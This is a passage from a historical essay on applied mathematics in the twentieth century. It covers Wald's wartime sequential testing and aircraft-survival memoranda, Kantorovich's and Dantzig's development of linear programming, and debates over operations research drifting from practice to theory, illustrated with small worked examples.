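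Casselman writes in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that thousands of wartime factories used sequential testing, apparently with great success. He also says that Wallis's memoir is practically the only source on how the group operated, so the evidence for that success may come largely from the group's own director. Even so, sequential testing changed what inspectors did, and they could see for themselves how many fewer shells they had to fire.

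### The aircraft that did not return

Wald is more famous today for his work on damaged aircraft. In the popular story, officers tell him they plan to armour the fuselage of their bombers, because returning planes have many holes there and few near the engines. Wald persuades them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there have not come back.

Wald left eight memoranda on the subject, and five of them deal with a different question, how to estimate a plane's chance of surviving a hit when nobody can examine the planes that were lost. Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego reconstructed his method in a guide to the memoranda, and Casselman goes through the memoranda's main example. Of 400 planes on a mission, 320 return without a hit. Another 32 return with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The other 20 do not return.

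Suppose that enemy fire brought down all 20, so that 80 planes took at least one hit, and that a plane has the same chance q of surviving each hit. Wald imagined the enemy firing dummy bullets that did no harm. The 32 planes that returned with one hit are only a fraction q of those that would have taken exactly one dummy bullet, so there would have been 32/q of these. Likewise 20/q² planes would have taken exactly two, and so on. Together these planes must number 80:

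32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80.

The solution is about 0.85, so each hit had about a 15 per cent chance of bringing a plane down. The first hit would have brought down about 12 of the 20 missing planes, and the second about 5. Wald then dropped the assumption that every hit is equally dangerous and calculated limits on how far the chances could vary.

Only one memorandum compares different parts of the plane. If enemy fire lands evenly over an aircraft, and returning planes have unusually few holes in one part for its size, then hits there are probably the deadly ones. This is the reasoning in the popular story. But the memoranda do not recommend putting armour anywhere. As Casselman understands it, the group normally answered the question it had received and left military decisions to the military. Wallis did write in 1980, nearly forty years afterwards, that the services had been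 inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, but he did not report that they changed their minds.

The memoranda survived because Wallis kept a box of the group's loose papers. He gave it to the Center for Naval Analyses, where Phil DePoy saved only Wald's work and published it in 1980. According to the centre's page on the memoranda, copies had circulated earlier, and analysts used Wald's method on data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. This is better evidence that the method was used in practice than anything known from the Second World War. Wald could not clarify its use in that war himself, because he died in an air crash in 1950.

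### The quarrel over who was chosen and who chose the problems

Leading mathematicians had tried to organise their own contribution before the panel existed. The American Mathematical Society and its sister society for teachers set up a War Preparedness Committee around 1940, with John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener among its members. In March 1942 Marston Morse of the Institute for Advanced Study and Marshall Stone of Harvard sent Bush and his colleagues a memorandum, *Mathematics at War*. (Marston Morse was not the Philip Morse of the antisubmarine group.) The memorandum led to a joint committee under Marston Morse, but Bush's organisation made little use of it.

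Kjeldsen's account draws largely on an essay by the historian Larry Owens. Ward Davidson, an official in Bush's organisation, met Morse's committee and afterwards could not imagine how abstract mathematicians would handle problems that seemed to him rather practical. Karl Compton, the physicist who offered Weaver leadership of the panel in October 1942, thought the committee had been ineffective because it was too "pure". Neither the society nor Morse's committee had a say in Weaver's appointment.

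When *Time* magazine quoted a science writer in 1943 as saying that a shortage of first-rate mathematicians had handicapped the country, Morse replied angrily that the authorities had failed to use mathematics early, "in adequate numbers and in the proper way". Stone and Weaver argued about whether a suitable personality should matter more than good mathematics. Weaver had "bent over backwards" to use Wiener, but did not renew Wiener's fire-control contract because the work was not practical enough. Weaver also had trouble with von Neumann, and the panel ended the contract of the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

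The society's leaders also expected money after the war to go to subjects that had visibly helped to win it, and some mathematicians feared that applied mathematics would gain at the expense of pure mathematics. Before the war, the prejudice had been against applied mathematics. William Prager, an applied mathematician at Brown University, recalled a widespread belief that people turned to applications when they found pure mathematics too hard.

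Weaver's side has the better case on who should choose the problems. Sequential testing came from an ordnance officer's complaint, and a committee of pure mathematicians probably wouldn't have thought of it. Stone and Morse have the better case on whom to recruit. Wald had begun as a pure mathematician in Vienna, and Whitney was a topologist. Rees had written her doctorate on abstract algebra but, like many colleagues, adapted to applied work during the war, as Williams (2003) describes in *Improbable Warriors*. A background in pure mathematics was evidently a poor reason to turn somebody away. It is harder to judge whether Morse was right about the delay, because nobody can know what those mathematicians would have done with another year or two.

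### After the war

The panel closed with the rest of Bush's organisation, but the Navy wanted to keep working with the universities. In 1946 it created the Office of Naval Research, which was the main channel for government support of research until Congress established the National Science Foundation in 1950. Rees ran the office's mathematics programme. She at first doubted that mathematicians would accept military money in peacetime, and she worried that the programme would split them by favouring applied work. About four-fifths of the budget went to applied mathematics and computing machines, but more than a third of the contracts had theoretical aims.

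The Navy was now paying some mathematicians for work they might have chosen anyway, rather than redirecting them as the wartime effort had, because it believed basic research would eventually matter for defence. Students benefited too. In *Interview with Hyman Bass* (2025), the algebraist recalls that scholarships and fellowships were easy to get when he was a graduate student. Rees said the support "doesn't come automatically," according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Mathematical model*, and she credited her success to being constantly on hand and watchful.

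Sequential analysis also lasted, but more securely among statisticians than in the armed forces. Wald published the theory openly in 1945 and a book on it in 1947. MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, credits him with making American statistics more formal and mathematical than British statistics. Yet when Medlin, Dennis and colleagues reviewed sequential analysis for possible use in American weapons testing, they found that the Defense Department had recently been underusing it. The theory still applies to the problem it was developed for, and the reviewers think it could save a lot of money, but this has not ensured that the military makes full use of it.

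Two university centres for applied mathematics also grew out of this period. Richard Courant, an émigré from Germany, had led his New York University department's work for the panel. Shields, in *The god Mars helped his fledging endeavor*, notes that its mathematicians kept contracts with military and other government bodies after the war, and the department became what is now the Courant Institute. At Brown, a programme in mechanics that began in 1941, before the panel existed, became a permanent division of applied mathematics in 1946. Applied mathematicians there could now appoint and promote one another, so they depended less on the approval of colleagues who shared the prejudice Prager remembered.

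## Linear programming in the Soviet Union and the United States

*Linear programming* is a method for finding the best plan when supplies are limited and everything is proportional, so that twice the output takes twice the material and is worth twice as much. Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician in Leningrad, developed it from a question about machines that peel logs and published it in 1939. George Dantzig, who worked for the US Air Force, arrived at it independently in 1947. American companies began using Dantzig's version within about four years, while Kantorovich's was little used in the Soviet Union for about two decades.

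### The Plywood Trust's question

Soviet officials had been pushing mathematicians towards industry for years. *Programming the USSR* (Boldyrev and Düppe, 2020) describes a 1930 congress where Otto Schmidt, an algebraist and senior science official, declared that mathematics must help build socialism. Kantorovich attended, aged 18. Four years later he was a full professor, and he went on to make his name in functional analysis, which treats functions as points in a space.

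In 1938 engineers from the Plywood Trust asked Kantorovich how to divide work among eight machines that peeled logs for plywood. Each machine handled five kinds of wood at different rates, and the trust wanted the largest possible output with the five kinds in fixed proportions. The best plan lies at a corner of the set of possible plans, so in principle one can find it by comparing the corners. Kantorovich estimated in *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1939; English translation 1960) that this would take about a billion trials, each with its own system of equations to solve.

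His shortcut was to look for a few numbers he called *resolving multipliers*. In one of his examples, a factory with three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe makes an article from two parts. In a day, a milling machine can make 10 of the first part or 20 of the second, a turret lathe 20 or 30, and an automatic lathe 30 or 80. If every machine makes equal numbers of both parts, the factory turns out 77 complete sets a day.

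If each first part counts as two second parts, a turret lathe produces more value making first parts (40 against 30), and the automatic lathe produces more making second parts (80 against 60). The milling machines do equally well either way, so they can split their time to make the numbers of first and second parts equal. The factory then makes 86 sets with the same equipment. With more parts and machines, the right ratios are harder to guess, but Kantorovich could find them by successive corrections. He thought solving a practical problem might take five or six hours, and checking the answer 10 to 15 minutes.

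The gain for the Plywood Trust was only 5 per cent, because its machines were much alike. The Russian history *Создание линейного программирования* ("The Creation of Linear Programming") cites a personal communication from a former colleague of Kantorovich's, who said the trust was quite satisfied with the calculations. No published record shows whether the trust ran its machines according to them.

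Kantorovich saw that many other problems had the same form, including oil refining, sowing, freight and cutting materials with little waste. He argued that most of them did not arise under capitalism, where owners made whatever brought the largest profit. Some critics objected that the official procedures for approving plans would get in the way, and he replied that once people recognised the benefits there was "no doubt that such changes will be made".

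### Prices without a market

Kantorovich's multipliers are a kind of price, and a small example shows why they caused trouble. Suppose a factory makes x lockers and y stoves a day. Each takes one sheet of steel, and the factory has four sheets. A locker takes one day of labour and a stove takes three, and the factory has nine workers. Only lockers go through the press, which can handle three a day. If a locker is worth 3 and a stove 2, the factory should maximise 3x + 2y subject to

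x + y ≤ 4 (steel), x + 3y ≤ 9 (labour), x ≤ 3 (press),

where x and y cannot be negative. The best plan is three lockers and one stove, worth 11.

Each limit has a price, the amount one more unit would add to the value of the best plan. With a fifth sheet of steel, the factory could make a second stove and raise the plan's value from 11 to 13, so the price of steel is 2. If the press could handle a fourth locker, the factory would make four lockers and no stoves, worth 12, so the price of press capacity is 1. The best plan uses only six of the nine days of labour, so more labour would add nothing and its price is 0.

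The prices also prove that no other plan is better. For any plan within the limits,

3x + 2y = 2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.

In this calculation the steel accounts for 8 of the 11, the press for 3 and labour for none. According to the labour theory of value, which is central to Marxism, a product's value comes entirely from the labour needed to make it.

Labour has no price here only because the factory has more of it than it can use. With six sheets of steel, the factory would make three lockers and two stoves and have steel left over. The price of steel would then be 0 and the price of a day's labour 2/3. This would have done little to reassure an orthodox Marxist, because the method would still treat labour as one scarce resource among several.

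Managers could also use the prices to make decisions without asking a ministry. In the original factory, a new product that takes one sheet of steel, no press time and a day or two of labour is worth making if its value is above 2. An official who had set the price of steel by decree might dislike a calculation that produced a different price.

### What the state planners objected to

Kantorovich wanted to plan the whole Soviet economy this way. He finished a book-length manuscript in 1942, after being evacuated from besieged Leningrad. His friend Sergei Sobolev, a well-connected mathematician, sent it to Gosplan, the state planning committee. Kantorovich recalled that at a meeting there in 1943, the statistician Boris Yastremskii told him that "the fascist Pareto", by whom he meant the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, also talked about an optimum. In 1944 Gosplan's chief statistician,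 Vladimir Starovsky, wrote that the committee could make no practical use of the proposals. Kantorovich decided it was dangerous to continue.

Kantorovich had reason to be afraid. Uchoa and Sadykov (2024), in *Kantorovich and Zalgaller (1951)*, note that economists were among the intellectuals Stalin's government persecuted most, and that it had executed the well-known economist Nikolai Kondratiev. Kantorovich had already played down the economic meaning of his multipliers in 1939, and he later called them "objectively determined valuations". His former student Anatoly Vershik writes in his memoir, *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming* (2007), that Marxists had no defence against the word "objectively".

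Gosplan also objected on practical grounds that a calculation for the entire economy would need an enormous amount of information and more computing than anyone could do by hand. This was reasonable in 1943, and Gosplan's economists repeated it in 1954. But by then they also accepted Kantorovich's methods for transport and for cutting materials, as long as only local or industrial planners used them. A single factory could do such calculations without a computer, and they didn't challenge Marx's economic theory.

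### The railway-carriage works

Cutting materials was a promising first application. One of Kantorovich's examples is to cut 100 boards in each of three lengths, 2.9, 2.1 and 1.5 metres, from pieces 7.4 metres long. The obvious method is to cut one board of each length from every piece, which uses 100 pieces and wastes 90 metres. His solution combines three cutting patterns, uses 90 pieces and wastes 16 metres.

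In the late 1940s Viktor Zalgaller, a geometer working with Kantorovich, applied the method to cutting steel at the Egorov railway-carriage works in Leningrad. Kantorovich's Nobel Prize autobiography, *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*, mentions only that the method saved material. His 1951 book with Zalgaller put the saving at 2 to 5 per cent for materials cut to length.

The works also had a target for delivering scrap metal. According to *Создание линейного программирования*, the first trials of the cutting method reduced waste so much that factories missed their scrap targets, which affected several metallurgical plants, and the method did not spread. Vershik also remembers that better cutting conflicted with bonuses for collecting waste. A popular retelling by the news site Nemoskva (2026) adds that the carriage works improved its use of metal by 4 per cent, nearly lost its bonus, and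 was then ordered to improve by another 4 per cent the next year. The website Scientific Russia tells much the same story without the figures. The conflict over scrap seems well supported, but the second 4 per cent may be an embellishment. Even so, it illustrates a real difficulty with targets that rise every year, because a factory that has found the best plan cannot improve on it.

The scrap target made some sense, since other plants' production plans depended on the scrap. Somebody had to lower the target at the carriage works and find those plants another supply. Neither Zalgaller nor the factory's director could do that, though Gosplan perhaps could have. Kantorovich had concluded by then that his method could succeed in individual factories only if national planning followed the same logic. Gosplan's approval of local uses was therefore less useful than it seemed.

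Freight planners had met a similar obstacle. In 1930 A. N. Tolstoi published a method for reducing the total distance goods travelled, in a volume that included plans for shipping sugar, salt, galoshes and matches across the whole Soviet Union. But the state planned transport in tonne-kilometres, so a shorter route would have counted as less work. Politics was a greater obstacle. The authorities condemned specialists as saboteurs for saying that the railways had a maximum capacity, and blamed wasteful routes on enemies of the state, which made a mathematical remedy seem irrelevant.

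### Dantzig at the Pentagon

Dantzig had spent the war planning Air Force programmes with desk calculators. In June 1946 he was looking for a university job, but his colleagues wanted to keep him. In an interview in INFORMS's *George Dantzig*, he recalls that they tried to hold his interest by suggesting that he mechanise the Pentagon's planning, which people still did by hand. The work became part of Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs). Linear programming gets its name from the military's use of "program" to mean a schedule of training, supply and deployment.

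Dantzig's model at first described which activities used which supplies but included nothing to maximise. Senior officers chose among the possible plans by issuing rules. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (Dantzig 1981), he complains that such rules turn into goals. He gives the examples of a naval officer who, when asked how to win the war, says to build battleships, and an Air Force general who asks for bombers. By mid-1947 Dantzig had decided that a planner must state the goal explicitly, as a quantity to maximise or minimise.

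Dantzig assumed that economists already knew how to solve such problems, so he visited Tjalling Koopmans in Chicago, who had worked on Allied shipping during the war. Koopmans had no method either, but saw at once what the model could do for economics. That summer Dantzig proposed the *simplex method*, which moves from one corner of the set of possible plans to a better one next to it, until no neighbouring corner is better. In the locker factory, the method could start with no production. A locker adds more value than a stove, so the method first adds lockers until the press is full, which gives three lockers, worth 9. It then adds stoves until the steel runs out, which gives three lockers and one stove, worth 11. The only other neighbouring corner is 1.5 lockers and 2.5 stoves, worth 9.5, so the method stops. When value and resource use are proportional to the amounts produced, a corner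 that is better than its neighbours is the best overall.

There are more than 10^100 ways to assign 70 people to 70 jobs, and Dantzig calculated that a planet covered with fast computers could not have examined them all since the Big Bang. By 1981 a single computer using the simplex method could find the best assignment in about a second. In *Origins of the Simplex Method*, Dantzig remarks that step-by-step improvement would occur to any trained mathematician. But he and his colleagues worked for nearly another year before they realised how well the simplex method performed.

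Working on practical problems also led the mathematicians to correct the theory. In his first proof, Dantzig assumed that no more limits would meet at a corner than were needed to define it. In the locker factory, this assumption fails if there are exactly five sheets of steel, because the steel, the labour and the press then all run out together. Dantzig expected such coincidences to be extremely rare, but they occurred in every practical problem that his Air Force branch tested. He and several other mathematicians then found ways to deal with them.

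Dantzig attributes the rapid progress between 1947 and 1949 to the promise of electronic computers, the interest in mechanised planning, the money available for applied research, and the wartime experience of mathematicians and economists. Koopmans organised a conference in Chicago in 1949, where economists, mathematicians and Air Force staff contributed. Kantorovich had no comparable meeting until 1960.

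### Oil refineries

Dantzig dates the first commercial applications to 1951 and credits them to Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who published *Blending Aviation Gasolines* with Bob Mellon in 1952. A refinery has limited amounts of several petrol components, which it can mix into different grades of fuel. Each grade has its own price and must meet requirements such as a minimum octane rating. If the qualities of a mixture are roughly averages of those of its ingredients, choosing the most profitable mixtures is a linear programme, like the locker factory's problem but with more products and limits.

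Linear programming later became widespread in the oil and chemical industries, where companies used it to reduce costs. A refiner would be a good client because it keeps the money it saves, and its staff can compare the recommended blend with the one they would have made and test the fuel. The problem also recurs whenever supplies or prices change, so the company can reuse the model.

A short chapter in Kantorovich's 1939 booklet explains how a refinery with several crude oils and several ways of processing them could use his method to produce as much as possible in the required proportions. Kantorovich had therefore already thought of applying the method to refining, as the American refiners did.

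### Other explanations for the difference

The Soviet and American cases differed in much more than the incentives of factories and refiners. Kantorovich published shortly before a war that put Leningrad under siege, whereas Dantzig began in peacetime, in a country the war had not damaged. Only 1,000 copies of Kantorovich's booklet were printed. When he published a purely mathematical version in 1940, he left out any reference to the booklet because he did not want foreigners to use his practical work.

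Stalin's rule also kept the two groups apart. Bockman and Bernstein (2008), in *Scientific Community in a Divided World*, write that mathematical economists in the two countries could communicate little in those years, and later found that they shared a research project and had much to learn from each other. Kantorovich was slow to join the exchange. When Koopmans wrote in 1956 to congratulate him on having anticipated much of the American work, he replied with a list of his other publications. An American economist who met him in Leningrad the next year found him almost paralysed with nervousness.

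Dantzig's algorithm was also better suited to general use. Uchoa and Sadykov point out that Kantorovich adjusted his 1939 procedure to the structure of each type of problem, while the simplex method was the first to handle any linear programme. This difference matters less for the carriage works, because Kantorovich and Zalgaller had a more powerful method by then. Their 1951 book gives a complete version of *column generation*, which solves problems with a vast number of possible cutting patterns by working out useful ones as it goes. Western researchers developed the technique independently several years later, and by 1963 a large paper mill was using it routinely to cut rolls. The mill is the closest comparison with the carriage works, since both had a cutting problem and a good method for solving it, but the mill succeeded more than a decade later, when computers were available.

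Comparisons within the Soviet Union avoid some of these differences. During the siege, Kantorovich worked out how far apart trucks had to stay on the frozen lake that was Leningrad's supply route, and he received a military decoration for it. After the war he did calculations for the atomic bomb. The government had rejected his economics but was evidently willing to use his mathematics when the military wanted an answer. Vershik recalls that in the 1950s Soviet military specialists studied linear programming from translated American books before these were publicly available, and that the specialists he met in 1957 had never heard of Kantorovich.

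Civilian officials could also act on mathematical advice. Around 1959 the authorities asked Kantorovich to study taxi fares, and he gave a team of 15 to 20 mathematicians a week to produce recommendations. In 1961 the government introduced a new fare system with an initial charge for each journey, which was still in use when Vershik wrote. Vershik's own example suggests that he goes too far in concluding that the Soviet economic system was incapable of accepting any innovation. But changing taxi fares needed one decision and did not require new targets for hundreds of factories.

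The government's attitude softened after Stalin's death. Kantorovich began to lecture openly on the subject in 1956, published his wartime manuscript in 1959 and won the Lenin Prize in 1965. He shared the Nobel Prize in economics with Koopmans in 1975. By the 1960s his group also had access to a computing centre. But Boldyrev and Düppe find little evidence that the work raised Soviet productivity. People count an automated management system for the steel industry among Kantorovich's successes, they write, but it is unclear whether anyone used its programming model satisfactorily. The limited evidence of gains in these years suggests that ideology and slow computers were not the only obstacles.

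It is too simple to contrast a good American client with a bad Soviet one. The Air Force paid for the research, but it wanted a way to schedule training, supply and deployment as they changed over time. In a 1963 preface, quoted in Cottle, Johnson and Wets's *George B. Dantzig (1914–2005)*, Dantzig wrote that a theory must in the end be judged by whether it can solve the problems it came from. In 1981 he wrote that the planning problem he had started with was still unsolved. In a new version of the *Reminiscences* (Dantzig 1983), he added that real-world planning tends to be improvised because so many special interests are involved.

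## Operations research after the war: from field studies to theory

The first formal teaching programme in operations research opened at the US Naval Postgraduate School in 1951. *How can OR/MS Educators Benefit From Creating and Using Taxonomies?* (Reisman, 2004) reports that students modelled real military operations and that the only available textbook was Morse and Kimball's account of the wartime work. About ten years later the subject had its own university departments and journals, and most of the American articles in those journals used no data from real organisations.

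### A science of managing

Russell Ackoff, a philosopher of science, helped to build the new discipline. In 1951 he and some colleagues set up one of the world's first departments of operations research, at the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland. The journal *Operations Research* began the next year and *Management Science* soon after it. Ackoff was president of the American professional society in 1956 and 1957, and co-wrote one of the first textbooks, according to INFORMS's *Memories of Russ Ackoff (1919-2009)* (2009). (INFORMS is that society's successor.)

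American universities welcomed operations research because a science of managing promised more status to business education, which had a vocational character, as Denizel, Usdiken and Tuncalp (2003) explain in *Drift or Shift?* Ackoff shared this ambition. In 1962 he called for students and staff who would do only research in the field. Otherwise, he thought, it would lose its place among the sciences and managers would treat it as a mere tool.

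British universities took up operational research more slowly. Practitioners founded the British society and shaped its journal, and they took many of the early university posts when teaching began. As early as 1957, *The Economist* reported that the Americans at an international conference in Oxford had talked more about elaborating their techniques, and the British more about case studies.

### Ackoff's argument

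By the 1970s Ackoff regretted what he had helped to create. In 1978 he gave two talks to the British society, and the first became Ackoff (1979), *The Future of Operational Research is Past*. The paper opens by declaring that American operations research is dead but not yet buried.

In extracts reproduced in McGee's Musings' *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (2003), Ackoff writes that by the mid-1960s most American operations research courses had teachers who had never practised it. Their students knew textbook techniques, and the journals and meetings were full of "abstractions from an imagined reality". He blamed the universities and the professional societies, and accepted a share of the blame because he had helped to start both.

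He then argues that this teaching damaged practice. In the first two decades practitioners had chosen methods to suit the problems, but now they looked for problems that suited their favourite techniques, distorting the problems if necessary. Managers came to identify the field with models and algorithms. Organisations dispersed or displaced their analysts, and the old mixture of disciplines disappeared.

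The rest of Ackoff's argument concerns the field's methods. He thought that managers usually face what he called *messes*, in which many problems affect one another and the people involved want different things, rather than separate, well-defined problems. An analyst who optimises one problem in isolation may make the others worse. He also attacked the profession's pursuit of objectivity and its habit of forecasting the future and preparing for it, arguing that a successful organisation tries to change its future. He concluded that the field had to rethink its methods, practice and teaching together. In the second talk he proposed that analysts help people plan for themselves instead of planning for them.

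The complaint about universities is separate from the complaint about methods. Finding the best depth for a charge to explode was a well-defined problem, and optimisation solved it. Dividing aircraft between bombing Germany and protecting convoys was a mess in Ackoff's sense, and Blackett could not settle it with better numbers, even though he worked among the commanders and had plenty of field data. Analysts would still have met such problems if they had never left the operations room.

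Pidd (2001), in *The futures of OR*, looked back on the argument after two decades. He agreed that universities had to stop teaching techniques in isolation, but thought the charge was always harder to make in Britain, where most graduate courses included project work in real organisations. He also noted that Ackoff had aimed much of his criticism at mathematical operations research in American universities.

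### What the journals printed

To test whether the journals had filled with abstractions, Reisman and Kirschnick (1994), in *The Devolution of OR/MS*, compared what *Operations Research* and *Management Science* published in 1962 with what they published in 1992. For *Interfaces*, a younger and more practical journal, the earlier year was 1972. Authors used the words "application" and "data" loosely, so a title that mentioned an application was weak evidence that the article contained one. Reisman and Kirschnick therefore graded the articles on a five-point scale.

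Denizel and colleagues report that "untested theory" already filled more than half the space in the two older journals in 1962, while "true applications" filled 30 per cent. The proportions were much the same in the early 1990s. But they also cite an earlier observer who said that most papers in the 1952 volume of *Operations Research* dealt with applications. If so, the shift toward theory took about ten years.

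Reisman later described the trend differently, writing with Oral in *Soft Systems Methodology* (2005) that theory was much more dominant in 1992 than in the earlier volumes. But Denizel and colleagues also did their own count, which supports the earlier date. They drew 300 articles at random from six journals, 100 from each of three periods, and left out histories, philosophical pieces and social-science surveys. In general, they counted an article as applied only if it studied a real setting with real data and the organisation that owned the data was involved in the study. They classed everything else as theory. The two coders agreed on 77 per cent of the 30 articles they both classified.

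| Location of first author | Theory, 1958–62 | Theory, 1978–82 | Theory, 1996–2000 | Articles in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 77% | 68% | 70% | 199 |
| United Kingdom | 20% | 25% | 50% | 39 |
| Other countries | 75% | 87% | 57% | 62 |

The North American share did not change significantly in 40 years, so Ackoff was complaining in 1979 about a situation that was already about 20 years old. British authors wrote far less theory throughout. They appear to have moved towards it in the late 1990s, but the evidence is 12 articles and the change could be chance.

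Professors are harder to blame for the turn to theory in North America because authors outside universities also wrote mostly theory. Around 1960, these authors wrote more than 40 per cent of the North American articles, and 77 per cent of their articles were theory, almost exactly the same share as for academics. In Britain, only about 16 per cent of the articles by authors outside universities were theory. American companies and research institutes evidently also employed people who wanted to build a science, or at least those were the employees who published.

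These counts also reflect only what an article contained when it was published, so an article about a hypothetical refinery counts as theory even if every oil company later uses its method.

### Theorists, consultants and the people between them

Corbett and Van Wassenhove (1993), in *The Natural Drift*, thought it was a mistake to ask only whether there was too much theory. They divided operations researchers into three groups. Consultants use standard methods to solve somebody's practical problem. Theorists develop new results for the discipline. Management engineers, who fall between the two, take on practical problems that the existing tools do not fit and adapt the tools in fundamentally new ways. Koopman's work on search would be an example of management engineering, since he had to develop new mathematics to answer a question about aircraft and U-boats.

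Corbett and Van Wassenhove conclude that "all is not well, but all is not lost either." They hypothesize that this middle group, the management engineers, fell behind the other two. Losing management engineers would matter because they also tell theorists which new methods are needed. Without them, consultants can keep using old tools and theorists can keep refining new ones without either group noticing a problem.

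The journal counts give the hypothesis little support. In North America the middle group's share of articles was 16 per cent around 1960, 26 per cent around 1980 and 23 per cent in the late 1990s. But most consulting never appears in journals, so the counts cannot show whether the middle group shrank as a share of all the work. Reisman and Oral accept that a drift occurred but doubt that it was natural. They argue that moving a field away from its problems takes money, and that American universities had plenty of it from the 1970s to the 1990s.

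A small scheduling problem shows how the drift toward theory can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a workshop has three jobs, and each needs cutting and then painting. Job A needs 1 hour of cutting and 5 of painting, job B needs 4 and 4, and job C needs 5 and 1. Each stage handles one job at a time. Doing the jobs in the order C, B, A takes 18 hours.

A simple rule does better. The scheduler finds the shortest time on the list and puts that job as early as possible if it is a cutting time, or as late as possible if it is a painting time, then repeats with the jobs that remain. This gives the order A, B, C, which takes 11 hours. No order can take less time, because cutting alone takes 10 hours and the last job cut still needs at least an hour of painting.

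But perhaps the manager has promised job C to a customer within 8 hours. The optimal order delivers it after 11 hours. The order A, C, B delivers it after 7 hours and takes 14 hours in all, and the manager would probably choose that. An analyst learns about the promise only by talking to the manager. A theorist can ask, without visiting the workshop, what happens with three stages, or fifty, or with cutting times that vary at random. Each of these questions can lead to a theorem that other theorists can check and admire.

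Researchers call this subject flowshop scheduling. Reisman, Kumar and Motwani found 170 articles on it from 1952 to 1994 and graded them from pure theory to genuine application (*Flowshop scheduling/sequencing research*, 1997). Reisman and Oral report that reviews of several branches of operations research found theory dominant throughout the branches' history. They describe the game theory articles in the three leading American journals up to 1995 as overwhelmingly pure theory that extended earlier papers in small steps.

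Universities reward this kind of work. A lecturer who needs publications for promotion can finish a theoretical paper without waiting for a client to supply data or act on advice. Referees have often had the same training, and if Ackoff was right about the teachers, many referees had never worked for a client either. Reisman and Oral give two examples from experience. In 1968 a senior member of a leading department announced that it should stop approving doctoral theses on applications, but the department did not do so. In the late 1980s Reisman submitted a paper on barter in international trade to *Operations Research*. The editor rejected it on the grounds that barter is negotiation, negotiation is game theory, and the paper used no game theory. Reisman replied that more than 35 per cent of world trade involved some form of reciprocity, and published the paper in a marketing journal. This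 is Reisman's own account, and the paper may have had other faults, but the reason he reports is a clear example of an editor using a technique to decide which problems belong to a field.

Practitioners published too little to balance the work of academics, since a company that has found a cheaper way to run its warehouses gains nothing by telling its competitors. By the late 1990s, academics outnumbered other North American authors by more than six to one. British analysts more often worked for a whole industry or a public body, which made it easier to publish. This may account for part of the difference between the two countries.

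### Work under other names

The journals are a poor guide to how much operations research was being done. Pidd, who had taught in universities for more than 25 years, found it hard to think of a legitimate sector of the British economy that had not recruited his students. Few had "operational research" in their job titles; they became business modellers, credit analysts or marketing analysts. In 1986 a commission of Britain's operational research society had listed this kind of absorption among the field's possible futures, and Pidd thought it came closest to what happened.

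The commission's survey weakens the case for the theory, though. The practitioners it consulted often used statistics and other quantitative approaches but reported little explicit use of the traditional mathematical techniques, so strong demand for analysts does not show that anyone needs the theorems.

Dynamic pricing, in which a seller keeps adjusting prices or the number of cheap places on offer, is better evidence. Pidd cites its large optimisation models against Ackoff's view that highly mathematical methods had little to offer on strategic questions. Suppose an airline can sell its last seat today for $150, or keep it for a business traveller who might pay $400 tomorrow. If the chance that one turns up is p, keeping the seat is worth $400p on average, so the airline should sell today only if p is below 150/400, or 0.375. A real airline has thousands of flights, and a connecting passenger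 takes a seat on two of them, so it needs a large optimisation model to work out what each seat is worth. These seat values are the same kind of price as Kantorovich's multipliers. The airline is also a good client, because it can compare its revenue with and without the model. Pidd gives no figure for the gain, so his example is evidence that companies use the theory, but it doesn't tell us how much they earn from it.

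Economic pressure and privatisation may also explain what Ackoff sought to account for, organisations' loss of interest in their analysts. *Paradigm Change in Operations Research* (Kirby, 2007) traces the British "crisis of confidence" of the 1970s partly to the end of the long post-war boom, when companies shrank or abolished their operational research groups. Privatisation later broke up large groups in coal, steel and energy. A study that Pidd describes found that groups inside British government departments were thriving, while many elsewhere had closed, mainly because of competition or privatisation. These causes had little to do with what professors published. But companies cutting costs tend to keep the people they think they need, and the same study found that some groups had failed to persuade their organisations of their value.

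British researchers reacted to the crisis by reconsidering their methods and their clients. Some developed approaches, now known as soft operational research, that help people with conflicting aims agree on what the problem is. Pidd cites informal reports that both academics and practitioners adopted these. American researchers reacted less strongly, according to Kirby, even though American journals had been more theoretical for longer.

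Assessments of the field's health since then have varied by country and by measure. *Reconsidering the Philosophical Basis of OR/MS* (2001) suggests that a long-predicted contraction may have arrived, with less hiring in universities and industry, and partly blames academic drift. Pidd, writing at about the same time, saw strong demand for graduates but no significant growth in the British or American professional society for 20 years. In a column written as a conversation and published by INFORMS (2010), an older analyst recalls teasing Ackoff about his three articles predicting the profession's end, each ten years after the last. The analyst asked him how far he would trust a doctor who had pronounced the same patient dead three times. Ackoff kept working with clients, including the brewer Anheuser-Busch, for decades after he stopped calling the work operations research.

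## Game theorists paid to work on nuclear arms control

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set it out in a book in 1944, and some people in the Pentagon soon had high hopes for it. In 1949 one analyst compared these hopes with those held for the atomic bomb in 1942 (O'Neill, 1990, *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*). In the 1960s the American government paid a group of game theorists to study disarmament talks with the Soviet Union. Mathematicians are still extending the theory they produced, but there is little sign that it affected the talks.

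### RAND and the theory of duels

RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, followed the pattern of the wartime Applied Mathematics Panel. At the end of his work for the panel, Warren Weaver had proposed that planners measure the "military worth" of an operation, a single figure for its gains and losses, and urged them to read von Neumann and Morgenstern. John Williams, RAND's chief mathematician, steered his staff towards games that resembled air warfare. *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* (Weintraub, 2016), a review of Erickson's *The World the Game Theorists Made*, summarises what followed.

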